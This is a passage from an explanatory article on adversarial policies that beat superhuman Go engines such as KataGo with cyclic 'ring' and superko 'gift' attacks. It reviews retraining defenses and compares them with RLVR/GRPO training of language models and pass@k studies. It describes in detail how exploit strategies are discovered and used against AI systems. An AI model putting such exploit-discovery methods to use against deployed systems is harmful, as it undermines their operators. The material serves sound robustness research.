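Without further training, the cyclic adversary also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often failed to predict the moves these engines made.

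In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang argued that even a 3.5% win rate is high. A player who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would be in the world's top 250, yet Wang, a weak amateur, could beat the adversary himself. Wu commented that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third engine, MiniGo, all badly misjudged the positions with rings that he tested them on. The adversary's low win rates are therefore probably due more to its training against KataGo than to the other engines evaluating rings better.

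The attack worked better on other engines when a person used it. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot set up by outsiders and the strongest bot then available on KGS. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the bot had enough points elsewhere. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent. According to FAR AI, Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

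*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises human players attempting the attack to build the inner group with barely enough room to live. They should then start filling the ring's liberties even if, by their count, the engine will win the race, because it usually plays elsewhere when it should be defending. The attack still takes solid basic skills, because the player has to stop the ring from breaking out and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In Pelrine's game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

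### A separate attack on AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta beat a different engine with a similar method. They treated a game against a fixed opponent as a problem for a single learner, whose best solution is the best response to that opponent. Exploitability measures how much that response gains. Like the KataGo adversary, their program used the victim's policy network to predict replies during its search. They first tested it on games small enough to compute the exact exploitability, including versions of the card game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard. Against strategies close to equilibrium, it found at least about 95% of the true exploitability.

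In Go, researchers attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between the two, but the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against that version and 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them by their head-to-head results would have picked the more exploitable engine.

Those attackers had trained against AlphaZero at full strength from the start. When the researchers instead began with a version that barely searched and raised its search in steps to 800 positions per move, they reported win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues give a lower figure for the same experiment, 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions per move. They report 90% only for AlphaZero without search.

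This attack is weaker evidence about superhuman engines, because nobody had tested these versions of AlphaZero against people. Wang and colleagues estimated their strength indirectly, by comparison with other programs, and their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human. Gleave and colleagues argued that the AlphaZero approach must be intrinsically vulnerable, because two teams had found distinct exploits in two programs. The two attacks do make it unlikely that the problem is peculiar to KataGo. But Timbers and colleagues don't describe how their attacker won at Go, so it is unclear whether the exploits were different.

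### Is an engine that loses this way superhuman?

The case for calling KataGo superhuman rests largely on ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win this share of their games:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating on the human scale from ELF OpenGo's wins over professionals and from games between engines. They put it at about 4,500 at 512 visits per move. The top-ranked human had 3,845, a gap that implies KataGo would have about a 98% chance of winning a game between them. However, ratings can't account for a weak player who reliably beats a strong one, so KataGo's rating is a good guide only to its results against opponents who play ordinary Go.

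*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that KataGo is not superhuman, since people can beat it. The post originally said that Go had been "unsolved". Its author removed the word after commenters objected that Go had never been solved, because a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known.

A more substantial objection was that a computer had found the winning strategy, using a great deal of computation. Press coverage such as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* also gave the computer part of the credit. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers. If a player used one to find a flaw in an opening Magnus Carlsen liked, and then beat him by exploiting it, people would still say the player had beaten Carlsen.

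One commenter answered that a fair comparison would need a simulator of Carlsen that a computer could query millions of times, and questioned whether the human would then really be the one beating him. The author thought the human would still deserve the credit. Nobody can memorize a winning reply to every position, so the computer can only supply a general idea, which the player must learn to apply.

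The author did see one difference between Carlsen and KataGo. Probably only another top grandmaster could exploit a flaw that a computer found in Carlsen's play, whereas KataGo loses to players who are far weaker in every other respect. This seems right, though nobody can test it without a copy of Carlsen to query. A person would also learn from the first few defeats, while a released engine keeps making the same mistake until its developers retrain it.

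## Why did the repairs fail, and what does that say about the cause?

Wu began retraining KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but researchers trained new adversaries that beat the improved networks. Tseng and colleagues then tried two more defenses. One was a nine-round arms race between engine and adversary, and the other was a different type of neural network. Every engine they tested still lost to some version of the cyclic attack.

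### Three measures of robustness

Robustness here means good worst-case performance, and Tseng and colleagues measure it in three ways. One is human robustness, which concerns whether an ordinary player could have avoided the engine's mistakes. In the definition, an observer who knows when the engine is about to blunder hands those decisions to a person of ordinary skill. If that person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, without hindsight, the engine is not human-robust. The observer is necessary because an amateur can't be expected to know in advance which few moves a superhuman engine will get wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, and this sometimes happens to spoil a trap.

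Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest adversary that beats the engine often enough:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T}\{\text{compute}(T) : P(\pi_T \text{ beats } \pi)\ge 1-p\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the engine, $T$ is a way of training an adversary $\pi_T$, and the adversary may use no more computation per move than the engine. At $p=0.5$, the minimum computation needed to train the adversary can't exceed what the engine took to train, because repeating the same training would produce an opponent that wins about half the games. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this minimum, since another attack may need less.

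Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the engine's results improve when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare the improvement against an adversary with the improvement against a copy of the engine whose search stays fixed. If the engine needs more search to beat a weak adversary than to beat the copy, it is poor at correcting its mistakes by searching more.

### Seeding self-play with rings

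Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He chose the positions from the adversary's games and took hours to add contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. He later added cyclic positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

KataGo had used this technique before. About 14% of its self-play games start from special positions, many of them from a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, which earlier versions misplayed. Wu also knew that engines misjudge rings, and in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* he dated the discovery to about 2020 or 2021. But Wang and colleagues note that nobody then knew an opponent could exploit the weakness consistently.

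The seeding stopped the original attack. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, the May 2023 network, playing without any search, beat the original adversary in 94% of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the new networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one data-center graphics processor), and the adversary began to win again. It still built rings, but at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the original, unseeded network fell from 97% to 56%, so it seems to have switched from exploiting one set of KataGo's mistakes to exploiting another.

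Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much of this training, and the May 2024 network, which had received over four times as much. The table shows the results against all three seeded networks.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
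| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares in the last column include the training that each adversary inherited from earlier ones. The adversary that built larger rings needed only 293 additional GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train its victim.

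In February 2024, between the last two networks in the table, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, this had cut the gift attack's win rate from 91% to zero over 200 games, and that of the ring with the fixed inner shape from 65% to 3%. The larger ring was a new variant, and it won more often than the variant the additions had just stopped.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. It exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones, as if it could then capture one stone back. The rule forbids the recapture, and an adversary group that should have died comes back to life. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by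 move 24, and it began offering stones at move 206. The first offers did no harm. The offers at moves 344 and 366 each revived a dead group, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

Pelrine learned each of these attacks from the game records and tried them on the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo didn't search. The ring with the fixed inner shape took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. But he won with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play.

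### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues ran their own adversarial training, starting from the unseeded KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the engine until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved engine. The engine played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

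In a seeded game, both players are copies of KataGo and can share the same mistake about a ring. In the arms race, KataGo instead faced an adversary that captures rings, so the win signal marked those positions as lost.

With 256 visits, each round's engine quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. The ninth engine beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a ninth adversary, which won 59% of its games against that engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much computation as training the engine.

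All nine adversaries captured rings, but in different ways. Some built a large group inside the ring, and others built a tiny one. Some settled the inner group early and waited for the engine to surround it, while others let the engine come into their own territory. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, because a player who understands one will almost certainly understand the rest. The usual defense is to capture the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties.

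An attacker outside the arms race would not have the intermediate engines to train against. To imitate one, Tseng and colleagues took an early snapshot of the original adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and trained it only against the ninth engine. With less than 5% of the engine's training compute, this adversary won 81% of its games against the engine at 512 visits. It also learned a ring attack on its own, using a shape called the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. The joint is normally unbreakable, because if the opponent plays one point in the gap, the owner plays the other. The adversary led the engine to build a ring containing several of these joints and then threatened to split one. The engine connected the joint, which used up the ring's liberties, and lost the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose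 stones the adversary had left.

This attack depended on shallow search. *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on these games, gives a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits. A second outside adversary, which started from the finished original, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The arms race had made the engine harder for a new adversary to beat when the engine searched deeply. But a longer run might have beaten deep search too, because progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

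### A network without convolutions

Every engine that had lost to the cyclic attack probably used a convolutional neural network. Such a network updates its information about each board point from the points around it, one layer at a time, so information from one end of a long chain takes many layers to reach the other. Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that the network counts liberties by passing information along a chain in this way. On a ring, the information would return to where it started, and because the network couldn't detect the repetition, it would count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

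Wu commented on *Go has been un-solved*, the original version of the forum post that denies that Go engines are superhuman. He estimated that this shortcut would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. If so, training would do little to replace it with a correct but more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that the main reason for the weakness was the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data.

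Tseng and colleagues tested the part about convolutions by training an engine with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch in each layer. The engine learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't inherit mistakes from KataGo. The researchers estimate that it plays at the level of the top human professionals with 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, the website's page on this engine, describes three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. The engine won two and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, the opening that KataGo had learned from seeded positions but this engine had never practiced.

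The original cyclic adversary, which had never played the transformer engine, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, compared with only 563 to train the engine itself, so the result is weak evidence of how much compute it would take to beat a well-trained transformer engine. It does show that the weakness doesn't require convolutions, since this engine has none and developed the same weakness on its own.

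Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the engine gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone so the ring no longer closed, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. A board this small leaves little distance for information to travel, so the network's depth is unlikely to be the main problem. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would judge rings correctly.

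### Missing practice or poor generalization

The simplest explanation of the original defeats is that self-play almost never produced rings whose safety was in doubt, so KataGo never learned to judge them. Adversarial training supplied those positions. The public run generated about 1.26 billion training positions between the start of seeding and the May 2024 network. If even 0.08% of them came from seeded games, the network had about a million to learn from. The arms race provided several million direct examples, from games in which a ring-building opponent punished the engine's mistakes. Both engines learned to handle the rings they had practiced on, then lost to rings that a person would consider nearly the same. The absence of such positions from training therefore can't be the whole cause. The engines also didn't generalize well enough from one kind of ring to the next.

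Wu gives a similar diagnosis in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's forum post about the defenses. Fights over rings vary in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how large the eye is, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and much else. Ten such differences with two options each would make 1,024 kinds of fight, but the engines in the arms race trained against nine adversaries. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but the network learns them because they come up often enough in self-play. Wu thinks that too little of this knowledge transfers to rings. An adversary then finds one or two of the remaining gaps more or less by chance, and nothing in its training pushes it to find others.

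This may also explain why seeding worked for the Flying Dagger. That opening starts from a known position in a corner, so a large collection of variations can cover most of what an opponent might try there. A ring, by contrast, can form almost anywhere and in many shapes.

Each variant of the attack was missing from training until an adversary found it. But KataGo usually plays well in positions it has never seen, so missing practice alone doesn't explain the losses, and the main issue is generalization.

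The repairs may have failed because the engines had too little adversarial training. Over all nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, about 1.3% of the compute used to train the original network. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training would make attacks on KataGo require too much compute to be practical, and no published experiment rules this out. If so, the network can learn to judge rings but does so very inefficiently. Tseng and colleagues also suggest this inefficiency when they name efficient generalization as one of two gaps, along with diversity in training.

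The gift attack shows a different failure of generalization. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes, even though one of its inputs marks moves that the rule forbids. The exact version of the rule makes no difference in nearly all positions, and similar shapes turn up in ordinary games where the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network learned too broadly that such shapes are harmless. Older KataGo networks he checked also misjudged these positions, so seeding with rings probably didn't create this flaw.

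Wang and colleagues looked for the ring weakness inside the network. They took pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a closed ring in one and a broken ring in the other. The liberties, the best next moves and the safety of every group were the same in both. They compared the activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each point of the board. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. When the ring was broken in both positions, these channels showed no unusual difference.

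The same channels stood out when the researchers gave one ring position to both the original network and a network trained with seeded positions. So closing a ring affects specific channels, and adversarial training changed those same channels. This supports the view that KataGo has trouble with closed loops, not with large groups in general. It fits Wu's double-counting idea but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has worked out what these channels compute. The two networks began to diverge around layer 21, so layer 26 may only be passing on an earlier error.

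Limited search is also part of the explanation, since an engine that could examine every continuation would never misjudge a ring. But the adversaries don't win by searching more than their victims. Three of them, playing without any search, won between 13% and 29% of their games against engines using 512 visits. Search also helps much more against some attacks than others. The gift attack depends on a mistake only two or three moves deep, so a moderately longer search finds it. A ring-building adversary can set its trap too far ahead for such a search to find, as the original one did. Against the strongest ring attacks, KataGo needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat a copy of itself, so it also fails the third measure of robustness.

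### Would more varied opponents help?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety in self-play contributes to the problem. Their arms race added variety, but every adversary in it descended from the one before. They name several methods that use more varied opponents or aim directly at an equilibrium, but none of the three defenses they tested in Go used them.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league. Alongside the main players, the league contained "exploiters" whose only task was to find weaknesses in the others, as well as frozen copies of earlier players. The main players had to keep beating all of them. A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), follows a fixed procedure. It keeps a population of strategies, works out the equilibrium mixture $\sigma_k$ of the strategies found so far, and trains a new one to beat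 that mixture:

$$\pi_{k+1}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,\sigma_k)$$

The new strategy joins the population, and the cycle repeats. If every response were exact, the procedure would eventually reach an equilibrium in any finite game. In Go, each response requires training another adversary, and in the nine-round arms race the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defenses. Training one hundred independent adversaries, each with as much computation as the one that discovered the bamboo-joint attack, would take about 140,000 GPU-days, more than three times what it took to train the May 2024 KataGo network.

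Some evidence suggests that varied training opponents help in simpler settings. In 2022 Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave trained agents in two simple environments against populations of opponents. New attackers needed more training to beat these agents, and larger populations gave more protection.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two other ways to add variety. MAESTRO varies the opponent and the environment together during training. MADRID searches directly for a varied set of situations in which an agent fails, and the paper presents it as a faster alternative to training an adversary. A faster way to find failures would address the most demanding part of the arms race, but the engine would still have to generalize from them.

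Variety in the attacks is also hard to maintain. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained language models against automated attackers, which often settled on a narrow class of strategies. The defending models still became more resistant to attacks they hadn't been trained on.

Poker programs have come closest to a guarantee. They use counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps a running total, at each decision, of how much better every action $a$ would have done than the strategy $\sigma_t$ actually used:

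$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v_t(a)-v_t(\sigma_t)\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the value of the choice in round $t$, weighted by how likely the other player and chance were to lead there. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy approaches equilibrium, with exploitability falling at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. In 2015 this method essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The no-limit version is too large to treat every decision separately, so programs had to simplify it. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at the no-limit version. The same year, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling showed that several other leading no-limit programs would lose more to a simple tailored opponent than they would by folding every hand. Like the Go engines, these programs played well on average but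 were highly exploitable, even with a method designed to remove exploitability.

DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, shows that equilibrium-seeking methods can work at a much larger scale. Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. Training penalizes DeepNash for moving away from a reference strategy, which is updated in stages. This helps the current strategy settle toward an equilibrium instead of circling around it. But Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute DeepNash's exploitability, and DeepNash's success against strong human players is the same kind of evidence that existed for KataGo before 2022.

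Researchers can measure exploitability exactly in small games, and in 2025 Max Rudolph and colleagues did so for five games with hidden information, over thousands of training runs. Methods based on fictitious play, populations of best responses and regret minimization did no better than simpler, general-purpose reinforcement learning. Unlike Go, these games are tiny and have hidden information, so the result doesn't show that a league would fail in Go. But it does mean that a guarantee proved for exact calculations is weak evidence of how well a method performs with neural networks.

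### What the repairs achieved

A developer who sees an attack can defend against it with a small fraction of the compute it took to discover. In the first round of the arms race, the engine reached its best results against the original adversary after 14 GPU-days of training, while that adversary had taken 2,223. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating an engine while attackers are still learning to exploit it. Their experiments instead let the adversary play unlimited games against a frozen engine.

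The defenses also made new attacks harder. None of the adversaries trained against the seeded networks or the nine-round engine matched the 97% win rate that the original adversary had achieved at 4,096 visits. The nine-round engine lost some general skill in gaining this resistance. It lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits, although it was still far stronger than any human.

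KataGo's networks have kept improving, and in May 2026 KataGo was still asking volunteers to donate computing time to its public training run, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. But the published attacks stop at the May 2024 network. KataGo also began releasing stronger networks of a larger design that month, which Tseng and colleagues didn't attack because they would have had to change their software. There seem to be no published results for a newly trained adversary against the networks of 2025 or 2026.

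All three seeded networks that researchers attacked resisted the old adversaries but lost to new ones. Today's networks probably still have exploitable weaknesses with rings, but no one knows how hard it would now be to find one. Shin Jin-seo's handicap wins and Ke Jie's livestream remark don't fill that gap.

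## Does training language models on verifiable rewards leave the same gaps?

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the methods used to train language models on checked answers. As in Go self-play, the model learns from its own attempts, and the only feedback on each attempt is whether it succeeded.

### One group of eight answers

A training step starts with a problem from a collection that people have assembled. The model writes a group of answers to it, usually 8 or 16, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

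$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only one answer is right, it gets +2.65 and the wrong ones get −0.38 each, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a routine one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

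The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same problem, which saves the memory other methods need for a second network that predicts the reward an answer should get. But if a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, 92% of its groups of eight answers will contain no right answer to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 1,250 will contain a right answer.

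*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the full objective, which training tries to maximize:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y_1,\dots,y_G\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of problems $x$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answers, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y_i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping this ratio removes any benefit from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ before the model writes new answers. Many versions also penalize the model for moving far from where it started.

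Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the underlying goal more simply, as the model's average success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V(x,y)\big]$$

where $V(x,y)$ is the verifier's reward. The direction of each update toward this goal is

$$\sum_x D(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,V(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

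Two weights determine what the model learns from. If nobody includes a kind of problem in the training collection, $D(x)$ is zero and mistakes on it don't affect training, just as positions that self-play never reached contributed nothing to KataGo's loss. And if the model would almost never write a solution, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is close to zero and that solution has almost no influence on training, even when the problem is in the collection.

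### How far the comparison with Go holds

Self-play and RLVR both learn from what the system itself produces, so KataGo can't learn from a ring it never builds, and a language model can't reinforce a solution it never writes. Both also get only one result for a long series of choices. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a right answer as much as the decisive step. KataGo's feedback is somewhat richer, because its search supplies a better target for each recorded move.

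Before RLVR begins, a language model has already learned something from human text about most standard methods and where they fail, so it should have fewer complete gaps in its knowledge than KataGo, which started from scratch. But the model also picks up bad habits from that text, and RLVR corrects them only if they reduce its reward on the training problems.

KataGo trained against copies of itself, which shared its mistakes about rings. Most RLVR problems have no such opponent. The answer key to a math problem, for example, doesn't depend on what the model gets wrong.

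However, an opponent of equal strength keeps the task difficult, while a fixed set of problems can become too easy as the model improves. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes through about 7,500 math problems. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so more and more of the training went to problems it had nearly mastered.

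Because people choose the problems, they can add ones that target a known weakness, as David Wu did with rings in KataGo's training. But they have to know about the weakness first, and weaknesses are harder to find in language than in Go. Go's rules limit a position to stones on a grid, while a math problem can use any wording and any numbers, and can include any irrelevant remark.

### Does training reach beyond the starting model?

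To find out whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, researchers give them many attempts at each one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With large $k$, pass@$k$ shows which problems a model can solve at all, since a problem the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%.

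Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a 2024 math competition, the starting models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

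Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers took 25 grade-school problems that the starting model rarely got right and read its solutions that reached the correct answer. For 24 of the problems, at least one of these solutions used valid reasoning.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. So the limit of training on verifiable rewards seems to come from which solutions the model samples, not from what its network can represent. KataGo's networks likewise learned to handle particular ring-shaped groups once they trained on games that contained them.

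One reply to these results was that the training runs were too short. ProRL, a training recipe from NVIDIA, keeps RLVR going much longer and includes measures to preserve the variety of the model's answers. Its developers argued that RLVR can greatly expand reasoning in areas where the starting model had little training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. (Fang Wu led this work, not KataGo's David Wu.)

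The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Two runs of the same model would also differ on questions it rarely gets right, but the gains and losses would be roughly equal. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside math, which partly supports ProRL's developers, although most of the losses were outside math too. Larger models changed less. Out of nearly 3,000 questions, one with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and lost 23.

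These counts are a poor measure of how useful the training was. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, in which neighboring points must have different colors, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts each. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the ProRL model only 30%.

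*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) found that many published cases of a starting model overtaking its trained version are statistically weak. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one met the criterion for a real crossover, but it did so narrowly and failed after a correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests had little power. One ProRL comparison with 1,000 problems would detect a real loss only about one time in five. The length limits also distort the comparisons, because starting models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often.

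Yang then used a higher limit and 1,060 competition problems, none of which were in the training data of one of the models. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. In separate runs that Yang controlled from the start, four small GRPO models fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind through 4,096. A model trained to imitate written solutions stayed ahead throughout.

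The losses came from a small minority of problems. Training had very different effects on two equally difficult problems from the 2024 competition. The starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Across Yang's comparisons, about 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve became locked in this way. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common answer. It still failed on most of these problems when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

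This resembles KataGo's errors with rings more than an ordinary loss of variety does. The trained model repeats one mistake, and more samples don't help, just as more visits often failed to help KataGo. The cause is probably similar too. The locked problems were new to the model, so training had not corrected its answers to them, and the model may have misapplied a habit that earned rewards on the training problems. But nobody has shown that an attacker can produce such problems at will.

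Chen and colleagues argue that losses of this kind can hide real gains. They found that training made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but made a larger number of other problems unsolvable. They attribute these losses to overtraining. Once a model gets even one in eight answers to a problem right, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 1. Further training on the problem can barely raise that score but still narrows the model's range of answers.

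Their method gives the most weight to problems for which all eight answers were wrong, and makes those wrong answers less likely. It gives less weight to problems with one to three right answers and skips those with more. On two of four benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's. It rose by 0.4 points on a third and by 10 points on the 2025 edition of the competition, but that edition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems.

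Later tests on somewhat larger models had mixed results. In *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), RLVR raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 figures are consistent with solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that pass@1 rose from 38% to 55% for another model of that size, while pass@64 stayed at 77%. The model still solved as many problems when given 64 attempts, but the first calculations in its solutions became much less varied.

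All these studies used models far smaller than today's best, and the results depend on the starting model. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), RLVR helps Alibaba's Qwen models more than Meta's Llama models. Any limit the starting model sets may be very high in the strongest systems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, so training on existing human mathematics doesn't confine such systems to proofs people have already written.

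### What carries over to other tasks

Gains from RLVR often extend beyond the kinds of problems in the training set. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO on a single collection of high-school competition problems and tested on six benchmarks, some from outside that domain. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters improved on all six, and its average score rose from 30.8 to 47.1. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 26.2 to 42.3. Transfer was weaker in an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, which barely improved on one benchmark and got slightly worse on another.

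Chen and colleagues trained on the same collection and also found gains on harder tests. GRPO raised accuracy from 28.5% to 39.6% on olympiad problems and from 7.4% to 10.8% on the 2025 competition.

Skill can also carry over from math to programming. DeepScaleR, one of the small models in Yang's study, was trained with RLVR only on math problems, yet it solved more programming problems in one attempt than its starting model. *DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that GRPO improved performance on kinds of problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data.

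Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. A verifier usually requires the final answer in a certain format, such as inside a box, so a model can score higher just by learning that format. Chen and colleagues reduced this effect by accepting a right answer in any box, and the gains remained.

Results also depend on how long answers are allowed to be. When Yang cut the limit on programming answers from about 8,000 tokens to 2,000, DeepScaleR fell below its starting model because it more often hit the limit before finishing. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models improved on math benchmarks even with random or inverted rewards. Those improvements can't have come from learning which answers were right.

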